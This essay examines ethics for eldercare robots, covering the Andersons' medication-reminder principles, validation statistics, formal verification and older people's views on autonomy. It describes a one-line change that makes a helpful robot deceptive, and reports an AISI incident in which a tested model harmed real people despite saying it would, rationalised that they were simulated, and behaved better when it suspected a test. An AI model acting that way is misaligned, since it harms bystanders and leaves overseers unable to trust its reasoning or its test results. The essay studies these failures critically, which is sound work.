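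The Andersons reply in Poulsen and colleagues that feelings often lead people to behave badly. They think a robot needs to recognise people's feelings and take them into account, but doesn't need any of its own. That seems right for reminders. If a resident snaps at the robot to go away, it should register her annoyance without having to feel annoyed. Malle himself thinks that a robot could recognise broken norms without emotion.

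Language models have also made part of Sharkey's assessment out of date, because they have the vocabulary to discuss moral judgements fluently. But the models that approved taking away people's wheelchairs and canes could do this too, so fluency is poor evidence that the rest of the assessment is out of date.

Sharkey's passing distinction between medical advice programs and robots has held up better. An advice program gets its facts from people, whereas a robot has to work out what is happening socially from its sensors, in real time. The Andersons moved from the first kind of system to the second when they went from MedEthEx to EthEl, which has no professional present to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

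Sharkey is especially concerned about robots that look after older people, because they would have to decide which activities to help with and which to prevent. She lists Robert and Linda Sparrow, who wrote about robots caring for old people in 2006, among those who question how far robots can care for people and respond to them as human carers do. A better ethical principle wouldn't settle that doubt, because a robot could time every reminder perfectly without comforting the person it looks after.

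Sharkey accepts that robots can offer people things they wouldn't otherwise have. She proposes identifying the roles that robots shouldn't fill and keeping robots out of them. She also wants the existing systems described more modestly, and suggests that the Andersons' work is really about "patient reminders".

### A helpful robot with one line changed

Another objection is that a robot able to help people in this way is also well equipped to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with two Nao robots, the model the Andersons used. One stood in for a human and the other was its assistant. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. Only the assistant knew which was which, and the "human" started walking towards one of them.

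About once a second, the assistant worked out from the human's direction which button it was heading for. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up, and gave each robot a score between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. If d is in metres, a robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one at least a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant chose the action with the highest value, and one line of code determined what counted as value:

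| Version | Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's score | Pointed to the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left it alone |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

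The experiment shows that helping and deceiving can use the same abilities. Each version of the assistant predicted what the "human" would do and how it would respond to advice, and only the goal differed. Somebody could likewise change EthEl's goal by reversing the sign of its harm scores, and it would then keep quiet about dangerous refusals. The experiment does not measure how easily a robot could deceive a person, because the "human" was programmed to go wherever the assistant pointed.

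This gives some support to people who want limited robots. Somebody can set a pill dispenser to the wrong time, but the dispenser can't work out how to talk a patient out of taking her heart medicine. Vanderelst and Winfield still favour ethical robots, but think that engineering can't prevent misuse. A robot could check its rules against a secure server and shut down if they didn't match, but this probably wouldn't stop a determined designer or hacker, so they call for regulation and legislation. Winfield adds, in Poulsen and colleagues, that when a robot's ethics consists of a few lines of code, those lines become a single point of vulnerability.

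### Why safety may not be enough

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins point by point. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but they describe three situations in which safety isn't enough. A robot that only avoids harming people won't pull anyone out of a river. A robot nurse with too little medicine for everyone has to choose whose safety comes first. Safety can also conflict with other values. A robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient always take her medicine, whereas EthEl can weigh the danger of skipping it against the patient's right to refuse.

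They add that a machine needs ethics in these situations only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a driverless car about to crash, which has no time to ask anyone. Care usually allows more time. A missed tablet often takes hours to do any harm, and a robot can message a nurse in seconds, although doing so reveals the patient's refusal. The argument for machine ethics is stronger when a patient is falling, or when a robot is alone with a patient and no one is answering.

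The philosopher Fabio Fossa, also in Poulsen and colleagues, describes a more troubling case. A robot gives food and water to a woman who is very weak but whose judgement is sound. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. The robot is safe because it never hurts her physically, yet most people would be horrified.

A simple rule to stop feeding the patient when she says so would prevent this. The robot could follow it without weighing anything. But the person who wrote the rule would have made a moral decision, and it might be the wrong one for a man with dementia who refuses every meal because he has forgotten that he is hungry. Alejandro Rosas, another of the authors, describes robots of this kind as following instructions such as "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers use ethical principles to write these instructions, but the robot doesn't use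 the principles itself.

Even a fixed reminder schedule involves an ethical decision. Suppose a pill dispenser beeps at 8:00, 8:10 and 8:20, then texts the patient's daughter. Both nagging and reporting can count against the patient's autonomy, so whoever chose this schedule decided how much nagging a missed pill justifies and when to tell the family. If the schedule is the same for a vitamin as for a heart pill, someone also decided, perhaps without noticing, to treat the two alike.

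Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept all this, because they want people to make the moral decisions and the designer of a dispenser is a person. But it makes their kind of robot less different from the Andersons', since the Andersons also settle their principle before the robot starts work. Once a doctor has entered the figures for a drug, anyone could calculate when EthEl will report a refusal and print the times on a card. EthEl therefore follows a schedule too, though a better one than the dispenser's because it depends on the drug.

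The difference is greater for robots that do many jobs. Formosa and Ryan discuss Robbins's later idea of "envelopment", which means confining a machine to a setting where its inputs, outputs and boundaries are known. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a closed box, so it can't hit anyone. A locked pill dispenser also fits this idea well. A robot that helps someone wash, dress and cook doesn't, because the person has to be in the space where it works.

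In a paper with colleagues, Adam Poulsen suggests a compromise in which the robot adapts to each person's values as far as safety allows. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed. If she is about to hit something, it locks her out of the controls and drives itself. This is an attractive way to prevent collisions, but it still lets the machine physically stop her from going where she wants, and someone has to decide how close she can get to a wall before it takes over.

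### How many decisions are undisputed

The two sides would leave many of the same decisions to people. The Andersons bar machines from acting on their own where ethicists disagree. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, they object to fooling vulnerable people into thinking that a robot has feelings for them. Formosa and Ryan recommend caution with care robots, partly because people exercise important moral skills by caring for others. Both sides also blame human beings for a robot's mistakes.

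Sharkey says that moral competence is needed in ambiguous situations, where there is no single correct answer. By that definition, the clear cases that the Andersons want to automate hardly need a moral agent. Both she and the Andersons would leave the unclear cases to people, however well people decide them. The remaining dispute is over how many of a care robot's decisions are clear. The Andersons write in Scientific American that most ethicists, given a description of the situation, would agree about what is permissible in many of the settings where robots are likely to work.

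The fourth glass of wine is a useful test, because several defenders of moral machines have said what the robot should do:

- Formosa and Ryan say that a relative should usually pour the drink, depending on how drunk the person is, because we don't normally override people's choices for the sake of their health.
- Erica Neely, in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks that a care robot should probably refuse if the person agreed to have it look after their health. A robot that only fetches things should bring the wine, and in palliative care the extra glass may do more good than harm.
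- The Andersons say that if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.
- Adam Poulsen ranks well-being above pleasure, which suggests no wine.

Some of this disagreement comes from missing facts. If everyone knew the person's health, what they had agreed to and how much they had already drunk, their answers might converge. But the robot would also need those facts, and a way to tell which of them matter. People who all believe in moral machines currently disagree about a request for a glass of wine, so the Andersons' rule would keep the robot from deciding. A robot in someone's home would get many ordinary requests like this one.

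Somebody also has to certify which decisions are undisputed. In the interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson says applied ethicists who know the field should work out the principles. If the same ethicists also certified that a case was settled, they would be checking their own work. Winfield proposes a public consultation before such robots come into use, followed by stricter regulation than other robots face. The standards and certificates that van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask for could be part of that regulation. The certifiers would have to say how much agreement is enough, since a consensus could mean four ethicists out of five or all of them. They would also have to say whether the people who live with the robot have a vote.

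## Whether a learned principle can be validated before a robot acts on it

Anyone who certifies a care robot needs to know that its principle is right, that the robot applies it to the right facts, and that the software and motors do what it recommends. Engineers call the first check validation, which tests whether a specification suits its use, and the third verification, which tests whether the machine follows the specification. The facts need a separate check because a robot can follow a good principle correctly and still email the doctor about a missed dose when the patient took her tablet an hour ago.

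### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' main evidence that their principles are right comes from their Ethical Turing Test, which adapts a 2000 proposal by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. In the original proposal, an evaluator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's conduct and one of a machine's. The machine fails if the evaluator picks it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than the person. The Andersons thought this was too low a bar, since people often behave badly, so they compare the machine with trained ethicists.

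Anderson and Anderson tested the principles from GenEth by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The program's answers matched 123 of the ethicists' 140 answers (88%). Picking one of two actions at random would match about half the time. The Andersons set no exact pass mark but call the result promising.

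One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched the program on all 28 questions. The other four matched it on 25, 25, 24 and 21, for a total of 95 out of 112, or 85%.

Of the 28 questions, 17 were training cases and the other 11 were held back to test what the program had learned. GenEth builds its principles to reproduce the answers to its training cases, so matching those answers is no evidence of how well it generalises. The 17 questions do show whether outside ethicists accept the answers that the program learned from.

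Some of the held-out cases were close to the training cases. In one driving case used for training, the driver was going far over the speed limit, and in a held-out case the driver was going slightly over it. Another held-out case repeated the training case with a bale of hay in the road but removed the vehicle close behind. If slight speeding scores half as much as great speeding, the car takes control from a driver who is slightly over the limit under the published principle. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, so they probably endorsed this too. Many drivers wouldn't, but they weren't asked. The medication questions have the same limitation, because ethicists answered them on behalf of patients.

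Anderson and Anderson stress that the 17 mismatches fell on 11 dilemmas and that none was a majority opinion. A minority of five ethicists is at most two, so two must have disagreed with the program on each of six dilemmas and one on each of the other five. Since the project's ethicist always agreed with the program, the four outside ethicists must have split evenly on those six. In about a fifth of all the dilemmas, the program had a majority only because of the project member's vote.

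The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment. The Andersons reply that this subject is ethically sensitive and that robots are less likely to work in it. But EthEl borrowed its principle from this dilemma. The Andersons also suggest attaching a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on how large a majority supported its training cases. This would help a robot treat disputed clauses differently from those all the ethicists accepted.

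They expect better results if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. Rewording might remove real misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier than the robot's job, because no one points out the ethical features to a robot when a resident waves it away.

### How much the test can show

Suppose a principle is wrong in a proportion *p* of the cases a robot will meet. The chance that it gets *n* randomly chosen cases all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out a value of *p* with 95% confidence if this chance is below 5%. For the 11 held-out dilemmas:

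(1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05

Even if the program got all 11 dilemmas right, the result would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 24%. This calculation favors the Andersons because it counts every majority as a correct answer, including any that depended on the project member, and treats the 11 dilemmas as a random sample of real cases, although people made them up.

A tester would need about 3,000 random cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A single mistake would raise the number of cases needed to about 4,700.

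In a hypothetical care home where 60 residents each take medicine four times a day and refuse 2% of doses, the robot would face about five refusals a day. With a failure rate of 24%, it would handle more than one of them wrongly every day. At 1 in 1,000, it would make a mistake every six or seven months.

However, these statistics leave out what can be learned by inspecting the Andersons' principles directly. MedEthEx, their medical adviser, can distinguish only 18 cases, so ethicists can check every answer. Their later Nao robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, which allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Many of these are impossible, since a battery can't be both low and full, and a panel could go through the rest in a few weeks. Checking every case is better evidence than 28 questions. It is also a major advantage of explicit principles, because nobody could do it for a foundation model,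 which accepts any sentence or picture.

The Andersons checked all 18 MedEthEx cases, but not independently. To support the answers to the 14 cases not used in training, they noted that these agree with Buchanan and Brock, the philosophers whose book Anderson and colleagues had already used for training. This agreement shows that the program extended the two philosophers' views consistently. A reader who thinks Buchanan and Brock are too quick to let doctors press patients would get no reason from it to trust the answers. The Andersons called the support preliminary.

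A computer can also check a principle for contradictions without an ethicist. Each of MedEthEx's three duty differentials can take nine values, from −4 to 4, which gives 729 combinations. In 151 of these, by the four clauses, each action is preferable to the other, so the program can't choose. One example is a woman who refuses a blood-pressure tablet that prevents strokes but leaves her too dizzy to go out. She refuses it partly because of a false rumour. Pressing her to take it has differentials of (4, −4, −2), which satisfies the third clause, and accepting her refusal has (−4, 4, 2), which satisfies the fourth. This conflict didn't appear in the 18 original cases because in all of them the treatment either improved the patient's life or left it the same. Medicines with unpleasant side effects are common, so a designer should want to find the conflict before the robot has to handle such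 a case.

Even a check of all 1,024 combinations covers only descriptions of situations. The Nao doesn't register which medicine a patient has refused, so ethicists could approve its answer to every combination and still object to what it does in many of the situations that a single combination describes.

### Wrong figures and missed signals

EthEl's decisions about a missed dose depend on the overseer's figures for harm, benefit and time. The overseer describes the harm as none, some or considerable.

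This illustrative example extends the earlier one about a missed tablet to other figures, under the same assumptions, including that harm builds up evenly. Let *H* be the greatest harm, scored from 0 to 2, and *T* the hours until it occurs. After *t* hours, the differential in favour of notifying the overseer is 2*Ht/T*. The third clause favours notifying once this differential exceeds 1, which happens after *T*/(2*H*) hours.

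If the medicine brings only a benefit, the fourth clause applies, and the differential has to pass 3 before EthEl reports a refusal. If the greatest benefit is *B* and it is lost after *T* hours, the differential takes 3*T*/(2*B*) hours to reach 3. If that is longer than *T*, EthEl never reports the refusal.

| Overseer's entry | Time before EthEl reports |
|---|---|
| Considerable harm after 8 hours | 2 hours |
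| Considerable harm after 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Some harm after 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Great benefit, lost after 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Some benefit, lost after 8 hours | Never |

Halving the hours a doctor enters halves the time before a report, so typing 4 instead of 8 gives the patient one hour to change her mind instead of two. Misjudging the size of a benefit can matter more, because changing it from "great" to "some" results in no report instead of one after six hours.

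Even correct figures may mislead if harm doesn't build up at a steady rate. If it grows with the square of the time, for example, harm expected to become considerable after eight hours would trigger a report after four hours instead of two. The right figures also vary between patients. Missing a tablet may be more dangerous for a woman who missed yesterday's as well, but none of the figures records earlier doses.

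Anderson and Anderson call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the scores without being part of the principle. They leave other parts of the robot to work out how large a harm is at a given moment and how likely that figure is to be correct. This keeps the principle simple, but a clause then produces the same result whether the doctor has measured the harm or guessed it.

A designer could deal with some of this by running the decision over a range of plausible figures. If a doctor thinks that considerable harm would take between 4 and 12 hours, the robot would keep quiet for the first hour and report after the third, whichever figure in that range it used. Between the first and third hours, its decision would depend on the doctor's guess. The software could warn her about those two uncertain hours when she enters the figures, before anyone refuses.

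The robot also has to detect what the patient does. A resident may hold a tablet under his tongue, or say "later" too quietly for the microphone. The Andersons' later robot can update its choice of action about ten times a second. Its software filters the sensor readings, which should remove brief errors. But if an error gets through and causes the robot to send an email, the email can't be taken back.

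Rare events make this worse. Suppose that a robot in the invented care home is 95% accurate at telling whether a resident has taken a dose. On a typical day, residents take 235 doses and refuse five. The robot would detect nearly all five refusals, but it would also mistake about 12 of the doses taken for refusals. Even if the principle were flawless, around 12 of the robot's 17 alarms would concern residents who had done what the doctor asked and had good reason to be annoyed.

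### Proving what a robot will do

Researchers can check most rigorously whether a robot does what its principle recommends. Their main tool is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. In one form, model checking, a computer searches every possible run of a program for one that breaks a stated rule, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of the runs.

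In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to a robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole. Winfield and others had already built the system with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. Before each move, a component called a consequence engine simulates the robot's possible actions and scores the results for each party. In one scheme, staying safe scores 0, a collision 4 and falling into the hole 10. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human, even if that means bumping into them.

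With one "human", the physical robot prevented the fall every time. With two, it saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues needed a finite world to check every run, so they rebuilt the experiment in software on a grid of 25 squares. The hole was in the middle, and the robot and two humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

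The model checker proved that the robot always reached its target. It couldn't prove that the humans never fell, because they sometimes did. In some positions the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot couldn't reach the human in a straight line without falling in itself. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved something narrower, here for the first human, h1:

□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

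The box means "always", and B(r, …) means "the robot believes …". Roughly, if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never come to believe that she has fallen in. They proved the same for the second human.

In the simulation, this held even when both humans walked towards the hole at once and the robot couldn't save both. In those cases the hole always blocked the robot's way to the second human, so the condition about a safe path wasn't met. Dennis and colleagues point out that this was an accident of the set-up. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and a different way of choosing between equally good squares would have changed the outcome.

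The proof is also about the robot's beliefs, so it would hold even if those beliefs were wrong. In the simulation, the program that runs the world signals to the robot when someone is in danger. In a care home, the robot would have to work this out from a camera, which could miss the resident completely.

A related project came closer to verifying an ethical principle itself. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a 2018 paper, describes a system called ETHAN, in which a planner proposes several plans and marks each with the principles it would break. A policy for the situation ranks the plans. The researchers used model checking to prove that ETHAN chooses a plan that breaks a principle only if every other available plan is worse under that policy.

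ETHAN assumes that ordinary operation is already ethical and reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances. This suits an aircraft with a failing engine better than a medication robot, which urges patients to take their medication and makes reports mostly during ordinary operation.

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) puts ethical reasoning in a separate layer on top of a robot's normal controls. The layer simulates what would happen and can change what the robot does. It also records its reasoning for later review. The researchers tried it on Nao robots, one of which played a human.

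Bremner and colleagues' supplement contains proofs that the robot's method of comparing options is consistent. Two different options can't each beat the other, and if the first beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third. MedEthEx's clauses lack this kind of guarantee, as the example of the blood-pressure tablet that causes dizziness shows. Bremner and colleagues make some assumptions about the real world, such as that distances from a danger can be put in order. That assumption is safe for distances, but an equivalent one about degrees of harm or loss of autonomy would be much more controversial.

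Engineers can now check the actual program that a robot will run instead of relying on a simplified copy. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a 2026 paper, notes that they can do this before the robot starts work, without slowing it down. It also suggests translating the proven properties into ordinary language. A nurse could then read, for example, that whenever the robot believes a patient has refused a dangerous dose, it will eventually tell someone, and she might notice that this allows too long a delay.

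### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, cost was a good reason not to attempt any of this for a commercial care robot. Proving properties of software used to take experts years, and the verification of one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

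The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, describes more lines than anyone could read, but nobody has to read them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again.

EthEl's decision program would be tiny compared with these libraries. It would probably now be practical for a manufacturer to prove that the program never reports a dose before it is due, never loses a reminder when the clocks change, and always chooses the action that the clauses favour. These guarantees are worthwhile because a reminder lost to a programming error does as much harm as one lost to a bad principle.

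However, making proofs easier to produce doesn't help anyone decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write for a company that sells verification and would gain from overstating what proofs can do, yet in *The proof is in the spec* they caution that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that the difficulty has moved to choosing these well. For example, if the specification rates a report to the doctor as harmless, a robot proven to meet that specification will still send too many reports.

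The Anthropic proofs also concern much simpler properties than good care. They show, for example, that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No one has defined nagging as exactly as engineers have defined a memory error, although the Andersons' scores are an attempt to do so.

### When answers and actions differ

Formal proof works for a short, explicit principle. When a foundation model controls a robot, testers mostly ask the model questions and count the correct answers, as in the ASIMOV safety benchmarks. The Ethical Turing Test also compares answers. Testing answers is reasonable for the Andersons' programs, because they use the same clauses to answer the ethicist's question and to choose the robot's action. With a language model, however, correct answers don't guarantee that the robot will act on the same principle.

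In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models it was testing had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the most serious case in a simulation. They took the model to the point just before the harmful act, then either let it continue its task or asked it about the situation.

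When researchers asked the model, it often answered that going ahead would harm real people, but it frequently went ahead when they let it continue from the same point. Adding increasing evidence that the people were real made its answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often it acted. Several other models showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't examine the training and so can't confirm this. A medication round is also a long task with a goal. A model might answer correctly that a robot shouldn't pressure a competent resident, and then pressure her because three rooms are left and her tablet is the only one still in the tray. The incident shows that a good score on questions is weak evidence that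 a care robot wouldn't behave like this, though it involved computer security and so doesn't show that one would.

The model's written reasons were unreliable too. It often argued, on poor grounds, that the people it was acting against were simulated. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that these people were real, so the clear errors all favoured finishing the task. A care home robot with the same bias would keep finding reasons to think that residents who refuse are confused. A nurse who read its log would see an explanation for every decision and might be wrongly reassured.

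### Trials before and after release

Testing in stages would let a manufacturer find some mistakes before they could harm anyone. The first stage should be a simulation that uses the same program the robot will run. Testers could give the program thousands of invented residents and include deliberately wrong figures, misheard words and hidden tablets. People who had no part in training the principle, including some who take medicine from carers every day, should judge the results.

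Simulation has limits even for simple robots. In the grid world, the first human never fell into the hole, while the physical robot usually failed to save both of its "humans". Anderson and colleagues ran their eldercare principle on a simulated robot and then on a real one, which is the right order. But this shows only that the robot can carry out the principle, and a trial would also have to show that residents are better off.

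Language models are harder to validate in simulation because they may detect that it is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues think that one newer model behaved better partly because it more often treated the situation as a possible test. They left another model out of this part of the study because it detected the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A robot that behaves well in a test because the residents are obviously invented may treat real residents differently.

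The next stage would put the robot among real residents but leave the decisions to staff. The robot would record what it would have done about each refusal, and a nurse would decide without seeing its recommendation, since people tend to agree with a suggestion they have seen. Someone would then need to investigate the cases where the robot and the nurse differed, because the nurse may be wrong and the resident may disagree with both.

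Collecting 3,000 refusals would take about 20 months in the invented care home, where there are five a day, or two months in ten such homes. Dangerous refusals are rarer and matter more. If only one refusal in 50 is dangerous, a single home would need more than 80 years to produce 3,000 dangerous ones. No trial can run that long, so the evidence about rare emergencies would have to come from simulation, staged exercises and a close reading of the principle.

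The manufacturer would need to keep counting mistakes after release, and to decide beforehand how many are too many. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, three or more mistakes in the first 500 refusals would happen only about 1.4% of the time. Three mistakes would therefore be a good reason to withdraw the robot and find out what went wrong.

This works only if someone notices the mistakes. A doctor can complain about a pointless email, but nobody is alerted when a robot wrongly fails to report a refusal, so staff would have to check a random sample of the refusals it didn't report. The manufacturer would also have to repeat much of the testing whenever it changed the principle, the sensors or the underlying model, because 3,000 good decisions by the old version are only indirect evidence of how the new one will behave.

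### What safety standards cover

The best-known international standard for care robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2014. That edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants that support a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, so a robot that manages medicine may fall under different rules, depending on the country and what its manufacturer says it is for.

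The standard mainly covers physical hazards such as crushing, electric shock, collisions, falls and loss of stability. Manufacturers must assess and reduce these risks, then check the results by methods such as inspecting the robot, taking measurements, running practical tests and examining the software. This work is essential for a robot like AIREC, the Japanese humanoid that lifts a mannequin out of bed, and no ethical principle could replace it.

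ISO 13482 also requires designers to keep the risk of harm from a robot's wrong decisions acceptable, either by making its decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of wrong ones. This could cover a robot that brings the wrong bottle, but it hardly applies to one that reminds a woman nine times about a vitamin or tells her doctor something she wanted to keep private, because neither action injures anyone.

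The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, goes further by giving designers guidance on ethical harms such as deception and loss of privacy, but it sets no pass-or-fail test for robots. Neither standard requires anything like the Ethical Turing Test or 3,000 supervised refusals.

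## Whether a robot may override a competent person

Safety standards hardly cover nagging or reporting, so only the principle the robot follows can protect a patient's choice. The Andersons' first medical principle strongly protected a competent patient's refusal, but the principles they later wrote for robots protect it much less.

### From MedEthEx to GenEth

In 2006 Anderson and colleagues wrote that a health worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision even when the worker disagrees with it, because patients should control what happens to their own bodies. In MedEthEx, pressing such a patient to reconsider has an autonomy differential of −3. None of the four clauses allows a value below −2, so no amount of harm can justify pressing the patient. If the refusal isn't fully autonomous, the differential is −2, and enough harm or lost benefit can justify it.

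The 2010 version in Scientific American drops this condition, so a risk of harm or of a serious loss of welfare is enough for the robot to challenge a refusal. The article assumes that the patient is competent, but that assumption doesn't replace the condition, because the earlier principle protected a competent patient's fully autonomous refusal. The Andersons may only have been simplifying for a magazine. Still, their robot could not have applied the condition, because none of the overseer's figures concerns the patient's reasons.

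The principle that GenEth produced for medication reminders leaves no doubt. Anderson and Anderson print it in full. Notifying the overseer is preferable to not notifying if it satisfies any one of three clauses:

1. Δharm ≥ 1
2. Δbenefit ≥ 3
3. Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

Here Δharm measures how much better notifying is than keeping quiet at minimising harm. Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1, and scores for benefit from −2 to +2. If a tablet would bring a little comfort and prevent no harm, notifying has differentials of (0, 2, −2) for harm, benefit and autonomy. These satisfy no clause, so the robot keeps quiet. If missing the tablet would do harm, notifying scores +1 on minimising harm and keeping quiet scores −1, a differential of 2. This satisfies the first clause, however much notifying infringes autonomy.

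The man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds shows the difference:

| Principle | Autonomy differential for challenging him | Lowest value the harm clause allows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx, 2006 | −3 | −2 | Accept his refusal |
| Scientific American, 2010 | Not given | No limit | Challenge it |
| GenEth, medication reminders | −2 | No limit | Notify the overseer |

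GenEth's scale also cannot represent the old distinction. Accepting a patient's refusal can score at most +1, however carefully the patient has thought about it. And because the scale has only one degree of harm, an hour's pain and a fatal infection can score the same.

The ethicist presumably never entered a case in which a person's refusal was harmful but fully autonomous and the robot should not report it. One such case might have led GenEth to prompt the ethicist for the missing distinction, so the fault lies more in the choice of cases than in the method.

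The robot would then have to recognise such a refusal, which the Andersons' later robot, a Nao, can't do. None of the ten perceptions that Anderson and colleagues list indicates whether a patient is competent, let alone whether a decision is fully autonomous. "Refused medication" would apply both to a retired pharmacist who dislikes the side effects and to a man who believes the nurse is poisoning him. The robot's autonomy scores measure how intrusive its action is and leave out how the patient reached her decision.

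### Why the clauses can't cover force

Because forcing treatment was never an option in MedEthEx, the autonomy score of −2 went unused and none of the training cases involves force.

A designer might be tempted to fill the gap by scoring force at −2 and keeping the clauses. Suppose a refusal that isn't fully autonomous exposes a patient to severe harm. Trying again is as likely to fail as to succeed, so it scores 0 for harm, and force would certainly work:

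| Action | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Try again | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Use force | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Trying again beats accepting, with differentials of (2, 0, −2), and force beats trying again, with (2, 0, −1). But accepting beats force, because its autonomy differential is 1 − (−2) = 3, which satisfies MedEthEx's first clause on its own. Each action loses to another, so the robot has no best choice. Ethicists would have to judge cases of force separately before anyone could learn a principle from them.

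### The case for a report

The Andersons have a good reply to much of this, which is that their robot doesn't force anyone to do anything. It reports a refusal only after a reminder, and only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. A person then decides what to do. Hooker and Kim go further and hold that such a report doesn't violate autonomy unless it blocks one of the patient's plans.

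The reply is stronger than it looks, because the robot can't tell whether a refusal is fully autonomous, but a nurse often can. If a woman refuses her heart tablet because of a false rumour, reporting her refusal may be the quickest way to reach someone who can tell her the rumour is false.

But it works much better for a new refusal than for a settled one. The man with religious objections could be reported 21 times during a week's course of antibiotics at three doses a day. The obvious remedy is to let the nurse record, after one conversation, that his decision is fully autonomous. The robot would then leave him alone unless his illness or treatment changed. This would bring back the condition from 2006, with the nurse applying it.

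### ACCOMPANY and the older person's choices

The medical ethicist Heather Draper and the philosopher Tom Sorell began from the older person's choices. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that started in November 2011 and adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, for frail but mentally able older people living alone.

Draper and Sorell (2012) point out in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms for the development and use* that nobody takes decisions away from younger adults because they are forgetful or have injured a leg. Age alone is no better a reason. A competent older person is entitled to make her own mistakes and may even have the right to judge what counts as an emergency. Draper and Sorell therefore prefer that a sensor alert the user, rather than a carer, when she has missed her tablets, so that she can decide whether to take them. By this standard,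 EthEl should ordinarily do no more than remind people.

Draper and Sorell accept some limits. Amanda and Noel Sharkey had asked what a lifting robot should do if someone told it to drop them from a high balcony. Draper and Sorell would have it refuse even a competent request, because the robot normally couldn't tell that the request was competent. But a robot normally can't tell whether someone is competent to refuse a tablet either, so the same argument could justify overriding that refusal. The balcony case differs because obeying would be fatal and the robot itself would do the killing.

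Draper and Sorell also allow outsiders to monitor a person who is asleep or ill, or whose ability to decide has been impaired by dementia. Genuine worry about someone's health can justify a check too. One man in the project's research had taken out his hearing aids for a nap and didn't answer the phone or the door. Nobody had a spare key, so the fire brigade broke the door down.

### What older people and carers thought

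*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports how 123 people in 21 discussion groups responded to four invented cases. The participants were older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Draper and Sorell wanted to know whether participants would agree that autonomy should normally come before safety, privacy, independence, social contact and "enablement", which means helping people to keep or regain abilities.

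Participants mostly thought a robot should accept a competent person's refusal. One participant in a French group said, "if they say no it should be no, shouldn't it?" They welcomed reminders to take medicine, but many disliked the idea of a robot that nagged. They thought human carers could coax and bargain, while a robot would probably just repeat itself until the person gave in.

Falls were the exception. Louis, who is 75 in the story, falls about once a week and usually gets up with the robot's help. Once he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. He still doesn't want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law every time. In every group, the prevailing view was that the robot should call for help whatever he wanted. Most people favoured a delay so that he could try to get up first, and one professional carer suggested ten minutes. He could also choose whom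 the robot called, as long as it called someone.

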